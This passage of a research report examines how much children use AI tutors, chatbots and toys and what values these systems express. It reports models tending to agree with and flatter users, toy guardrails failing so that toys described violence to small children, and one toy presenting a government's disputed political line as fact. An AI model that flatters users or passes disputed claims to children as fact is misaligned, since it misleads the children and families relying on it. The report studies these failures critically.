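European figures are similar. According to LSE (2026), about seven in ten of the more than 25,000 children surveyed in 17 countries used generative AI, often without choosing to, because it was built into a search engine or an app such as Snapchat. In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom found that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 used generative AI, and that 11% had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend" (*Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation*, 2026).

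Researchers have relied on parents for data on younger children. In a survey described in THE Journal's *Research* (2025), 29% of parents of children aged eight or under said their child had used AI for school-related learning. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) reports that nearly half of parents had bought an AI toy or considered buying one. That figure includes parents who only considered it, so it doesn't show how many children have such a toy or how long they play with it. SSRS, which questioned 1,004 parents of children up to age eight for the toy survey, notes that many hoped the toys would encourage good behaviour. Nearly one in five wanted the toy to be a friend to their child.

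These surveys reached children through their parents. SSRS (2026) invited the children in the March survey through adults on its opinion panel. Pew weighted its sample to represent teenagers who live with their parents, as Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* explains. The samples are likely to miss children in care or in chaotic homes, who may have the most reason to look for a companion. The March survey did not measure how many minutes children spent using AI, or cover companion apps or toys.

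### What their devices record

Ofcom has better evidence on time spent because it also tracked children's devices. *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) used software on a phone, tablet or computer to track 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each between October 2025 and March 2026. A third of them opened ChatGPT at least once; the share was 16% among those aged 8 and 9 and 48% among those aged 13 and 14. The children who used ChatGPT spent an average of 1 hour 3 minutes on it over the 28 days, or just over two minutes a day, compared with 52 minutes a day for YouTube users.

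This is probably an underestimate. Ofcom measured only one device for most children and could not track Chromebooks or computers kept at school. In the American survey, 47% of AI users aged 9 to 12 used AI on a school device. A chat with the assistant inside Snapchat would also count as time on Snapchat rather than as AI use. But Ofcom counted any visit longer than a second, so some of the users it counted opened ChatGPT by accident. It also warns that use varies enormously between children, so a few heavy users could account for much of the total.

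Use is also growing so fast that any of these figures can quickly become outdated. In Qustodio's *Annual Report 2025*, the share of children using the ChatGPT app rose from one in 11 in 2024 to almost one in three in 2025. Qustodio sells parental-control software, so its data come from families who monitor their children's devices. In Poland, PKDP's *Internet of Children 2026* (2026) found that 43% of children aged 7 to 14 had used ChatGPT.

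### Take-up of AI tutors in schools

Susanna Loeb, who directs a Stanford University centre for research on tutoring, says in the SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that researchers' "biggest finding is that the take-up is very low". Her group's evidence comes from two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor, reported in *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned primary pupils in two American school districts to use the tutor either alone or with a person who encouraged them but did not teach reading. Schools were supposed to provide at least two 30-minute sessions a week, but only 61% of pupils assigned to work alone in one district and 53% in the other ever used the tutor. Those groups averaged 2.18 and 5.23 minutes a week.

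The claim that children use AI tutors for about two minutes a week comes from the first of those averages. That average describes 90 pupils at five after-school sites, using one product that the researchers do not name, but rawveg's AI-assisted blog post *Two Minutes a Week* applies it to "a great many children". The paper is inconsistent about whom the average covers. Its abstract gives two to five minutes as the average for pupils who used the tutor, while the results section gives it for everyone assigned to work alone, including those who never logged in. If the results section is right, pupils who logged in at least once averaged about 3.6 minutes a week in the first district (2.18 ÷ 0.607) and 9.8 in the second (5.23 ÷ 0.533). Either way, average use was far below the 30 minutes a week at which, according to the provider, pupils typically start to benefit.

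On average, pupils used the tutor in only four to five weeks of a 14- to 31-week programme. In the weeks they used it, they averaged 13 minutes in one district and 26 in the other, so the main problem was that they rarely started. A human helper increased use by about one minute a week in the first district and 4.4 in the second, but reading did not improve. Carly Robinson, who led the research, told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026) that this does not necessarily mean AI tutoring fails, since pupils never came close to the intended amount of use.

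The best usage logs come from Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education non-profit Khan Academy. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed its use over two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy during compulsory sessions. Khanmigo was one click away and would not give them the answers. The pupils practised for about 30 minutes a week but opened only 1.7 chats a week with the tutor. In the second year, 96% of the 563 pupils with detailed records messaged it at least once. The median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake.

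In January 2026, Khan Academy set the tutor's chat window to open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to join in during practice. Its *Learning in the Open* acknowledges that early use varied, while *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, by its founder, Khan, rejects the conclusion that AI tutoring has failed. The Tennessee results cover the old design, and a tutor that starts conversations could have much higher take-up.

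Loeb's remark also covered Amira, an AI reading tutor that some American states have spent heavily on. Comparable logs for Amira do not seem to be public. One mother in New Mexico said her daughter used it and her son refused to try. According to LA School Report, Amira's leaders point to the extensive earlier work behind the platform, but that does not show how long children spend on it.

### Hours in a school year

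The table puts these figures on a common scale to give a rough idea of how much contact each system has with a child. It assumes a school year of 36 weeks, ignores holidays, and treats each child's rate of use as constant all year. This last assumption overstates contact with the tutor, since pupils tended to use it for only a few weeks.

| Kind of contact | Assumed use | Hours per school year |
|---|---|---|
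| Lightly used tutor | 2.18 to 5.23 minutes a week, the averages in Robinson and colleagues | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Tutor used as planned | Two 30-minute sessions a week | 36 |
| Typical young ChatGPT user | 63 minutes every 28 days, from Ofcom | 9.5 |
| Daily companion user | 20 minutes a day, seven days a week | 84 |
| Weekly values lesson | 45 minutes a week, with none cancelled | 27 |

The companion figure is the weakest because the 20 minutes is a guess. There seem to be no published measurements of how long children spend talking to companions. Five minutes a day would total 21 hours, and an hour a day would total 252. A child who talks to a companion every day could easily spend more time with it than in weekly lessons about values, since that would take only about six and a half minutes a day. But few children may talk to one daily. In Common Sense Media's survey, 5% of AI users, or about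 4% of all the children, discussed feelings or personal problems with AI every day.

The lesson figure applies to a timetable like the Ghana pilot's weekly sessions. Positive Action takes more time, about 35 hours a year, but the federal trial's results suggest that extra hours do not guarantee a change in values.

Total hours also don't show how much of the time each child spends taking part. Suppose pupils do half the talking in values lessons and share it equally among a class of 25. Each child would speak for about 32 minutes a year. In a chat, the child takes part in every exchange, and the system can respond to what she has said. She also chooses when to talk. A girl who copied her homework might ask about it on the evening when she feels guilty, while her class might not reach the unit on honesty until months later.

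She is also free to avoid the subject altogether. If the weekly lesson were entirely about values, the daily companion user would have to spend about a third of her 84 hours on moral matters to match it. If she spent 2% of that time on them, the total would be 1.7 hours. For the lightly used tutor, 2% would be two to four minutes a year.

### How often the conversation is personal or moral

No survey seems to have asked children how often they raise moral questions with AI. The nearest evidence is about personal questions, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. In Common Sense Media's survey, 37% of AI users (about 32% of all the children) had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, and 13% of users (about 11% of all the children) did so at least weekly. Nearly half of users (49%) had asked for advice on decisions about their future or goals. Pew found that a much lower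 share, 12% of teenagers, had used AI for emotional support (Jungco, 2026, *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows*). A child may well ask a chatbot about a quarrel without thinking of it as emotional support.

Personal questions can also be moral ones. One child in the American survey wrote that "sometimes we use it for advice on friends or dating or whatever", and advice about friends often involves loyalty, promises and telling the truth. But when asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% of children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and only 5% a chatbot. Among those who rated their happiness at six or less out of ten, 16% chose a chatbot.

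Tutors have far fewer such conversations. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages that pupils sent Khanmigo during mathematics exercises. About 39% were bare answers to its questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts and 13% were low-effort replies such as "idk". Another 14.5% had a mathematical question or some reasoning. The remaining 9.3% were off-task, including requests for jokes and essays, small talk and gibberish. Chats averaged about four pupil messages, so 1.7 chats a week would produce roughly 245 messages in a school year. About 23 of those would be off-task, the only category that could include a confession about copied homework.

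The children who use each kind of system most also differ. In Robinson and colleagues' trials, the pupils who used the reading tutor tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education services, so a school that relied on its AI tutor to teach values would tend to miss the pupils who were struggling most with their work. Personal conversation with AI was more common among lonely children. Of the AI users who felt lonely at least sometimes, 45% had discussed their feelings or problems with it, compared with 31% of the others.

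## What values these systems express to children, and how they are set

Suppose the girl who copied her homework mentions it to an AI system. The values she hears in the reply can depend on the company that trained the underlying model, first on a vast body of text and then on examples of how to behave. They may also depend on another company that built a tutor or toy around that model, wrote its instructions and chose its filters. The girl's own wording can change them too, and usually nobody controls the whole result.

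### From the training text to the child's question

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of web pages, books and other text. The developer chooses the sources and removes some material, but nobody decides line by line what the collection should teach about honesty. Adults wrote nearly all of it, and much of it is in English, so the views of English-speaking adults who write online are probably over-represented. Developers rarely publish a full list of their sources, so schools can't check them.

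The developer then trains the model to act as an assistant. People or other AI models compare possible replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. The largest developers write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution. A small number of employees therefore make choices that affect every product built on these models.

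Training does not always produce the behaviour the document describes. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec a "north star" and describes tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. When OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully meet the new version, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

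Next, the company that makes the tutor or toy writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the child's first message. The child usually doesn't see it. It might tell the model to ask questions instead of giving answers, or to play a rabbit who loves sharing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A toymaker can therefore decide much of what its toy praises and discourages.

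AI companies do little to find out who is using that freedom. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, signed up as a developer with five of them. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then made a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in under 15 minutes. Parents can't easily check either. Two US senators complained in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), that toy companies disclose almost nothing about how, or whether, they build evidence-based practices into their models.

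A small change to a system prompt can also have large effects. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated topics. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Nobody had retrained the model. A similar edit to a tutor's prompt could reach every pupil the same day.

Filters, which come after the instructions, are separate programs that check the child's message, the model's reply or both, and block anything that breaks their rules. The company that makes the product usually chooses the filter, sometimes using rules from a model developer. OpenAI, for example, offers teen-safety policies to outside developers. Khan Academy's system also alerts an adult linked to the child's account when it flags a conversation.

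Filters in AI toys have often failed. Common Sense Media judged 27% of the outputs in its toy tests unsuitable for children, although all three products had guardrails. Its testers raised difficult subjects on purpose, so a typical child would probably hear less of this. PIRG's *Trouble in Toyland 2025* found that guardrails varied and could "break down entirely" (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). A year later, NBC News found that a plush cat sold for children as young as three, with a promise of "safe roleplay", described massacres and gang rape. *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to stop selling it online.

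Even a reliable filter would be a weak control on values. Filters screen for subjects such as sex, drugs and self-harm, but a reply can express a bad value without mentioning any of them, such as "Everyone copies sometimes, so don't worry about it." A strict filter could also stop a useful conversation. For example, a filter that blocks talk of crime could stop a child from admitting that she stole something.

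Finally, the child influences which values a chatbot expresses, so two classmates using the same product can get different answers about the same act. A child chooses what to ask and may include her own view in the question. "Was it wrong to copy?" may get a different reply from "My teacher gives too much homework, so it's fine to copy, right?", especially since models tend to agree with their users. Earlier conversations can matter too. OpenAI's revised Spec has a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want, so a chatbot that remembers a month of complaints about a teacher might treat the copying more leniently.

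### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most of these govern the model's own conduct. Honesty, for example, requires the model to be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about, but not to try to make its users honest. A model could follow this rule while helping a girl who lies to her teacher every week, as long as it never lied to her.

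Human agency is the exception because it concerns what the user should be able to do. Newsroom America summarises it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That is a widely shared view about how people should live, but a family that puts obedience to parents or religious duty first might not want its eight-year-old to hear independence encouraged in every conversation.

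OpenAI also wants the model to avoid substituting its own judgement for the user's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. The model should instead consider how users might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. In OpenAI's example, someone might regret sending an angry email after reflecting on it. The model can raise this possibility, but the user decides what to do.

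This approach suits adults better than children. An adult who regrets an angry email has usually gone against her own settled commitments, and the model is reminding her of them. A nine-year-old may not yet have a settled view on copying. What she would endorse on reflection depends partly on what people and the AI system tell her while she is reflecting. Deferring to her intentions therefore doesn't keep the system neutral, because the conversation may help to form them.

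Mowshowitz compared the two versions of the Spec and found that OpenAI had removed the warmer terms "kindness", "love humanity" and "be curious", the last two of which had been section titles. OpenAI described this as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The change may make little practical difference, since "care" partly overlaps with the removed terms. But "care" also includes following relevant social and professional norms, which adds social conventions to a list of moral values and leaves unclear whose conventions apply when a child in Jakarta uses a model trained in San Francisco.

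In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI announced additional principles for users aged 13 to 17, which it says are based on developmental science. According to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, the model should put teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage them to seek support in the real world, suit its language to their age, and be clear about what it can do. Apart from the encouragement to turn to other people, these rules are meant to protect teenagers and give little guidance on what kind of people they should become.

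The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on character. Anthropic hopes Claude will be a good and wise agent, and asks it to avoid even the white lies that many people consider polite. It wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing and to support their growth and ability to think for themselves. Anthropic also regards moralising as disrespectful. If the girl asked about copying, Claude might therefore help her see why it misleads her teacher, but it should be slow to lecture her if she only mentioned it in passing. Mowshowitz contrasts this approach with OpenAI's values, which he calls "rules of action", and thinks the October revision widened the gap.

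Khan Academy has narrower aims for its tutor, Khanmigo, and designed it to withhold answers and ask questions so that pupils do the work themselves. This expresses values such as effort and independence, and perhaps academic honesty, without stating them. Pupils may not pick up those values from being refused an answer, and some may just use a different chatbot for their homework.

| Source of the values | How the AI should behave | What the user should become or be able to do |
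|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Follow human intent, limit harm, tell the truth and take care | Understand, choose and act for herself |
| OpenAI's under-18 principles | Put safety first, speak suitably for the user's age and be clear about its limits | Turn to people offline for support |
| Anthropic's constitution | Have good character, avoid even white lies and avoid moralising | Think for herself and do well in the long term |
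| Khanmigo's design | Ask questions and withhold answers | Do the schoolwork herself |

All four documents say far more about how the AI should treat a child than about whether the child should be generous, fair or brave. The developers have reasons for this restraint, since a company that tried to shape the character of millions of children would face questions about its right to do so. But anyone hoping these products will deliberately teach morality won't find that in the documents.

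The youngest users have the least guidance. OpenAI's under-18 principles start at 13, the minimum age for ChatGPT, although Ofcom's tracking found that 16% of children aged 8 and 9 had opened it. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults, and under its constitution, Claude should use judgement when it seems to be talking with a minor. Yet toymakers sell toys that run on such models to children as young as three. OpenAI has said that it is the toymakers' responsibility to "keep minors safe", Landymore reports. The developers' documents therefore leave much of the decision about what a small child hears to toymakers that may have published no guidance of their own.

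### What models express when researchers test them

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, is the largest study of values in real conversations. The researchers took 700,000 anonymised conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and removed those that were purely factual or otherwise called for no judgement, leaving about 308,000. Claude models then identified the values in each reply, and the researchers grouped the results into a list of 3,307 values.

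Most of the values Claude commonly expressed were about doing a job well. Helpfulness and professionalism each appeared in about 23% of the conversations, followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness. More distinctly moral values depended on the subject. Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries and mutual respect when people asked for relationship advice, and accuracy when they asked about controversial history. This suggests that a child who uses a chatbot mainly for schoolwork would mostly encounter values about doing a task well, which resemble the performance side of character education more than the moral side.

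Claude strongly supported the values that users expressed in 28% of the conversations, reframed them in about 7% and strongly resisted them in only 3%. When it was supportive, it repeated the user's own value in about a fifth of cases, for example by valuing loyalty in reply to someone who wrote about its importance. The counts don't show whether this was ordinary tact or flattery. These results suggest that a chatbot may reinforce children's existing values more often than it introduces new ones.

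The study is a limited guide to what children hear. Anthropic used its own models to study its own product, whose users were supposed to be adults. There seems to be no comparable study of children's conversations, or of any AI tutor or toy. A system prompt could also completely change the values a tutor expresses.

Researchers who study cultural slant usually give models questions from surveys that people around the world have already answered. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues asked five versions of OpenAI's GPT ten such questions about matters such as respect for authority, trust and the importance of religion, and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. All five models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the models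 to answer as someone from a particular country, the newer versions' answers moved closer to that country's views in 71% to 81% of cases.

That last result shows that a company building a product can partly undo a slant in the underlying model with a one-sentence instruction. For example, the company could tell a tutor used in Jordan that it is talking with Jordanian children. But in up to three in ten cases, the instruction didn't help or made the match worse. A national average is also a crude target because families within a country disagree about religion and authority.

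On politics, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups in the US. Models trained with human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, while some models without that training were closer to people on lower incomes. This means the slant did not come only from the training text. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge replies from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw a left-wing slant in most models on most questions, but less of it when the researchers had told the models to be neutral. A reply that people see as slanted can still be accurate.

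Survey questions may exaggerate how firm these opinions are. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), examined a popular online test that asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements. Models often declined to choose unless the researchers forced them to. Their answers changed depending on how they were forced and with small changes in wording, and changed again when they could reply at length. A child is unlikely to ask a chatbot to pick from four options, so the open replies are a better guide to what she would hear.

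Moral advice has the same weakness. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave moral dilemmas to four models and to people, wording each choice in two ways so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to the other. Most of the models leaned towards "no" either way and so reversed their advice, while people did not show this pattern. In the homework example, a model with this bias might answer "no" to "Should I tell my teacher I copied?" and also "no" to "Should I keep quiet about it?" The models were also more inclined than people to favour doing nothing. The researchers traced both biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot, which is meant to improve its behaviour.

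A child learns a lasting view more easily from a consistent source, so a system's inconsistency may limit the harm it can do through indoctrination. Developers have replaced nearly all the models in these studies, and the newest ones could be more consistent. The tests cost little to repeat, and a company that sells a tutor to schools could run them on its own product and publish the results.

### The Miiloo toy

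Some answers raise the opposite worry, that they are too consistent. In late 2025, NBC News tested several AI toys on sale in the United States. One was Miiloo, a plush toy from the Chinese company Miriat, advertised for children aged three and over. It was among the top inexpensive results when shoppers searched Amazon for an AI toy for kids, according to excerpts from NBC's report in Raicu's *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti*.

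When the testers asked whether Taiwan was a country, Miiloo repeatedly lowered its voice and insisted that "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", and said this was an established fact. This is the Chinese government's position, but Taiwan's elected government rejects it, and most countries avoid formally recognising Taiwan as a state. An accurate reply to a child would have said that people disagree. The testers also brought up the comparison between China's leader, Xi Jinping, and Winnie the Pooh, a joke that Chinese censors suppress. Tangermann reports in *An AI-Powered Toy Is Regaling Children With Chinese Communist Party Talking Points* that the toy called the comparison "extremely inappropriate and disrespectful" and described such remarks as malicious and unacceptable.

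The second reply expresses a value more clearly. The first presents a disputed political claim as fact, but in the second the toy rebukes the speaker and treats mocking a political leader as a moral offence. The same toy readily explained how to light a match and sharpen a knife, so its limits on political speech worked better than its limits on dangerous advice to small children, whoever set them.

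NBC's tests do not show which layer produced these answers. At times the toy indicated that its makers had programmed it to reflect Chinese Communist Party values, but a language model's account of its own programming is unreliable. The most likely source is the underlying model. Since 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid content that undermines national unity, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek gave journalists similar answers about Taiwan in early 2025. Miriat may have bought access to a model made for the Chinese market and sold the toy abroad without changing the model. Miriat could also have written the position into the system prompt, or a filter could have substituted a stock reply. Anyone with access to the same model could narrow down the source by asking it the same questions without the toy's instructions.

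The remedy depends on where the answers came from. If Miriat inherited them, anyone involved may not have intended to influence American children, and the fix is for importers and shops to test what they sell. Lawmakers have given political content little attention so far. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys* (2025), from Senator Blackburn's office, describes a letter from two senators to six toy companies, not including Miriat, about sexual, violent and otherwise inappropriate content.

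### Governments that choose the system

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China also published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Companies would need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors. They would also have to provide a mode for minors and let guardians see summaries of a child's use, set time limits and block particular characters. In another article of the draft, the agency asks companies to train on data that fits core socialist values and traditional Chinese culture.

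China's official list of core socialist values has twelve items, including patriotism, harmony, honesty and friendliness. In one respect the Chinese approach is more open than the American one, because the state names the values it wants citizens to hold, while American developers mostly describe how the AI should behave. The Chinese approach also goes further by covering the training text, which schools and families cannot change. It is unclear how closely companies could follow a rule about training text, because a model needs far more text than any ministry could approve.

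El Salvador plans to use one chatbot throughout its public schools. In December 2025, xAI (2025) announced that it would deploy Grok in more than 5,000 schools over two years and provide personalised tutoring to over a million pupils. The government and the company will develop the system together. NDTV reports the plan alongside President Nayib Bukele's wider school reforms, which stress discipline and courtesy and ban "inclusive language". Neither xAI's announcement nor NDTV's report says that the tutor will enforce those rules, but a government that helps to write its instructions could easily add them. The reforms started before the Grok project, which *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (Global Voices, 2026) still described in April 2026 as "expected to reach" the country's schools.

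Other governments are buying access to existing products. Singer (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed to provide AI tools and training to over 200,000 students and teachers in the United Arab Emirates, and that 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan were to get a version of ChatGPT for education. A ministry that signs such a contract accepts the developer's values unless it negotiates changes. It can switch supplier if it dislikes those values, but a pupil whose school has only one tutor can't.

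None of these studies involved children using the products at home. The testers of Miiloo were journalists who already knew the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and were checking for it. A four-year-old who has never heard of Taiwan may not ask about it, and if she did, she might soon forget the answer or repeat it for years. Transcripts and survey scores record only a system's output, so they can't show which would happen.

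## Whether children adopt moral claims that an AI states

Two kinds of evidence help show whether a child would believe the claims of a toy such as Miiloo. Economists have compared pupils taught before governments changed the curriculum with pupils taught afterwards. Psychologists have run short experiments in which a doll, robot or chatbot gives people its opinion.

### Textbooks in China and religion lessons in Germany

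Lectures did poorly in the trials of ethics teaching, yet directive schooling can change what students believe. The clearest case is China, where the government rewrote the high-school politics curriculum as part of a reform meant to give students "a correct worldview". Provinces switched in different years between 2004 and 2010, each starting with the students who entered high school that year, so two students from the same province who started a year apart could spend three years on different textbooks. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces to see whether students taught under the old and new curricula held different opinions.

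Simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading, because students with the new books were younger on average and the provinces that switched early tended to be richer. Cantoni and colleagues instead used difference in differences, which compares the change between year groups in a province that switched with the change between the same year groups elsewhere. For example, if trust in officials rose by 0.3 points where the books changed and by 0.1 where they did not, the estimated effect of the books is 0.2. This works only if opinions would otherwise have moved in parallel. That seems reasonable here, because opinions jumped with the first year group to use the new books and had not been drifting in that direction before.

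Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common. They also saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets. The textbooks had promoted all of these views. The effects were about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to between the 54th and 58th. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the students had apparently absorbed particular claims rather than become more trusting in general. The effect was no weaker among those who had left school earlier.

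Other parts of the reform failed. The government wanted students to care more about the environment, but if anything their views moved the other way, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth. Students' sense of national identity did not change significantly. The results for behaviour were mixed. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks and bonds, as one might expect of people who distrust markets, but they were not significantly more active in politics or more likely to have worked with classmates from ethnic minorities. (Undergraduates had few chances to vote, so the result for politics says little.)

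The students' answers look more like a shift in opinion than recitation. If the students had merely learned which answers to give, the answers should have bunched around a new "correct" one. On trust in local government, however, the most common answer was 3 out of 5 under both curricula, while the share who answered 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points. Some doubt remains because criticising the government can be risky in that country, even though the survey was confidential. Only 18.6% of the students invited took part. The researchers later took a paper version to the dormitories for students who had not responded. Of those they asked, 78% completed it, and the effects were in the same direction as in the original survey on eight of twelve measures.

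In Germany, the change went in the opposite direction. From the 1970s onwards, states ended compulsory religious education at different times and let pupils choose an alternative, usually ethics. Arold, Woessmann and Zierow (2022), in *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?*, compared year groups and states in much the same way as the Chinese study. In three datasets, they found that people who had been at school after the change were less religious as adults, prayed less, went to church less and were less likely to belong to a church. Few studies of any kind of schooling have found effects on what people do decades later.

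However, Arold and colleagues report that the reform did not affect adults' ethical and political values. This finding matters more for moral education than the effect on religion does, but it does not show that lessons about values achieve nothing, because pupils who gave up religion classes generally took ethics instead. The study therefore compares one kind of values teaching with another, and the two may have taught ethics equally well or equally badly.

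These reforms probably succeeded where many character programmes failed because they taught pupils things they did not already know or do. A sixteen-year-old has little first-hand knowledge of how honest provincial officials are, so a textbook can give her an opinion where she has none. Prayer also has to be taught. But a pupil in a character programme already agrees that lying is wrong and struggles mainly to act on that belief, so telling her again adds little to what she believes.

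The politics course was also compulsory for three years and tested in the college entrance exam. Exam pressure is probably not the main explanation, though, because Cantoni and colleagues found similar effects among science-track students, for whom the politics test mattered much less.

The contrast with character education is also smaller than it appears. The federal trial of seven American programmes could reliably detect an average effect of about 0.15, so it might have missed one at the lower end of the Chinese range. Much of what it measured was behaviour, and the Chinese reform also had mixed results on behaviour. Neither reform is evidence that lessons make people kinder or more honest. They show that a state that controls years of lessons can shift opinions on distant subjects a little and can encourage or discourage a religious practice. A ministry that supplied one AI tutor to every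 school would have similar control over the content, but at the rates of use found so far, pupils would spend only minutes with the tutor, compared with years with the textbook.

### A talking doll and three robots

*My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a toy could change children's moral judgements. Forty children aged 4 to 10 watched short videos on a tablet that asked whether various acts were OK. Two of the acts were moral wrongs (teasing and hitting another child) and three broke conventions (taking out a toy at snack time, standing up during story time and wearing a costume to daycare). The children first answered alone. When they answered again later, 12 heard a talking doll called My Friend Cayla say that each act was OK, 14 heard an adult say so, and 14 heard no opinion.

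On the moral questions, children with the doll were more likely than those who heard no opinion to change their answer from "not OK" to "OK" (p = 0.033). The difference was not significant for the conventions (p = 0.142). The adult shifted children's answers about conventions, but not significantly about morality. These results could mean that a doll can more easily persuade a child that hitting is fine than that standing up during a story is fine. However, Williams and colleagues suggest that some children were testing the doll to see how it would react, and that others thought it did not know the rules of daycare.

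Chance is at least as good an explanation. Twelve children answering two moral questions can give at most 24 answers, and the researchers had to discard any where the child had said "OK" from the start. Children with the doll changed their minds about conventions almost as often as about morality, and finding a significant result for only one of these does not show that the two differ. The researchers also made six such comparisons. A common correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.008. Only the adult's overall effect meets that threshold, and the p-value for the doll's effect on moral answers is well above it.

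Williams and colleagues then gave 31 of the children a box with a treat inside and asked them to wait up to five minutes without looking. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to look, starting with hints and ending with a direct instruction. The eight children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, slightly longer than children left alone (4 minutes 53 seconds). Children with the adult waited 3 minutes 51 seconds. Some children scolded the doll, including one who called it "very naughty" and moved the box out of its reach.

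The two tasks differ in much the same way as those in the sticker experiment. A child risks nothing by tapping "OK" on a tablet, but opening the box meant disobeying an adult who was about to come back. The children also gave their second set of answers with the doll beside them, and nobody asked them again in private or a week later. Some may have gone along with the doll for a moment without changing their view of hitting.

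The doll was also much simpler than today's AI toys. A researcher controlled it from a phone, it had a toddler's voice, and it did not argue with a child who disagreed. A toy that runs on a language model can answer when a child asks why teasing is OK, and can keep trying to persuade the child. That could make it more persuasive, but it would also have more chances to say something a child finds silly. Williams and colleagues expected a toy to have more influence if it sounded like an adult or if the child had known it for longer.

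Stronger evidence that children follow machines comes from a task with no moral content. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiment. Asch asked each participant which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch and sometimes gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group on about a third of those occasions. Vollmer and colleagues used three small humanoid robots as the group and tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school in Plymouth, England.

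The 22 children who sat with the robots made more mistakes than the 21 who did the task alone, but only in rounds where the robots answered wrongly. In those rounds, 74% of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answer, compared with about half expected from random mistakes, since each round had two wrong lines to choose from. Adults who did the same task followed a group of people but not a group of robots.

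This result is hard to generalize to AI tutors. The children could see which line was right, so those who gave the robots' answer were probably going along with them rather than learning from them. Asch found that people mostly stopped conforming when they could write their answers down privately. He also found that conformity dropped sharply if even one other person disagreed with the group, and a child with a tutor faces no group at all. Vollmer and colleagues did not run the experiment with other children in place of the robots, so they could not say whether robots have more or less influence than classmates.

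They also acknowledge that the children may really have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots in and treated them as fellow participants. This would hardly matter in a school, because the teacher tells pupils to use the tutor and some of her authority may pass to it. Researchers could usefully repeat either experiment with a current language model by asking moral questions, letting the model give reasons, and asking the children again in private some days later.

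### Whom children believe

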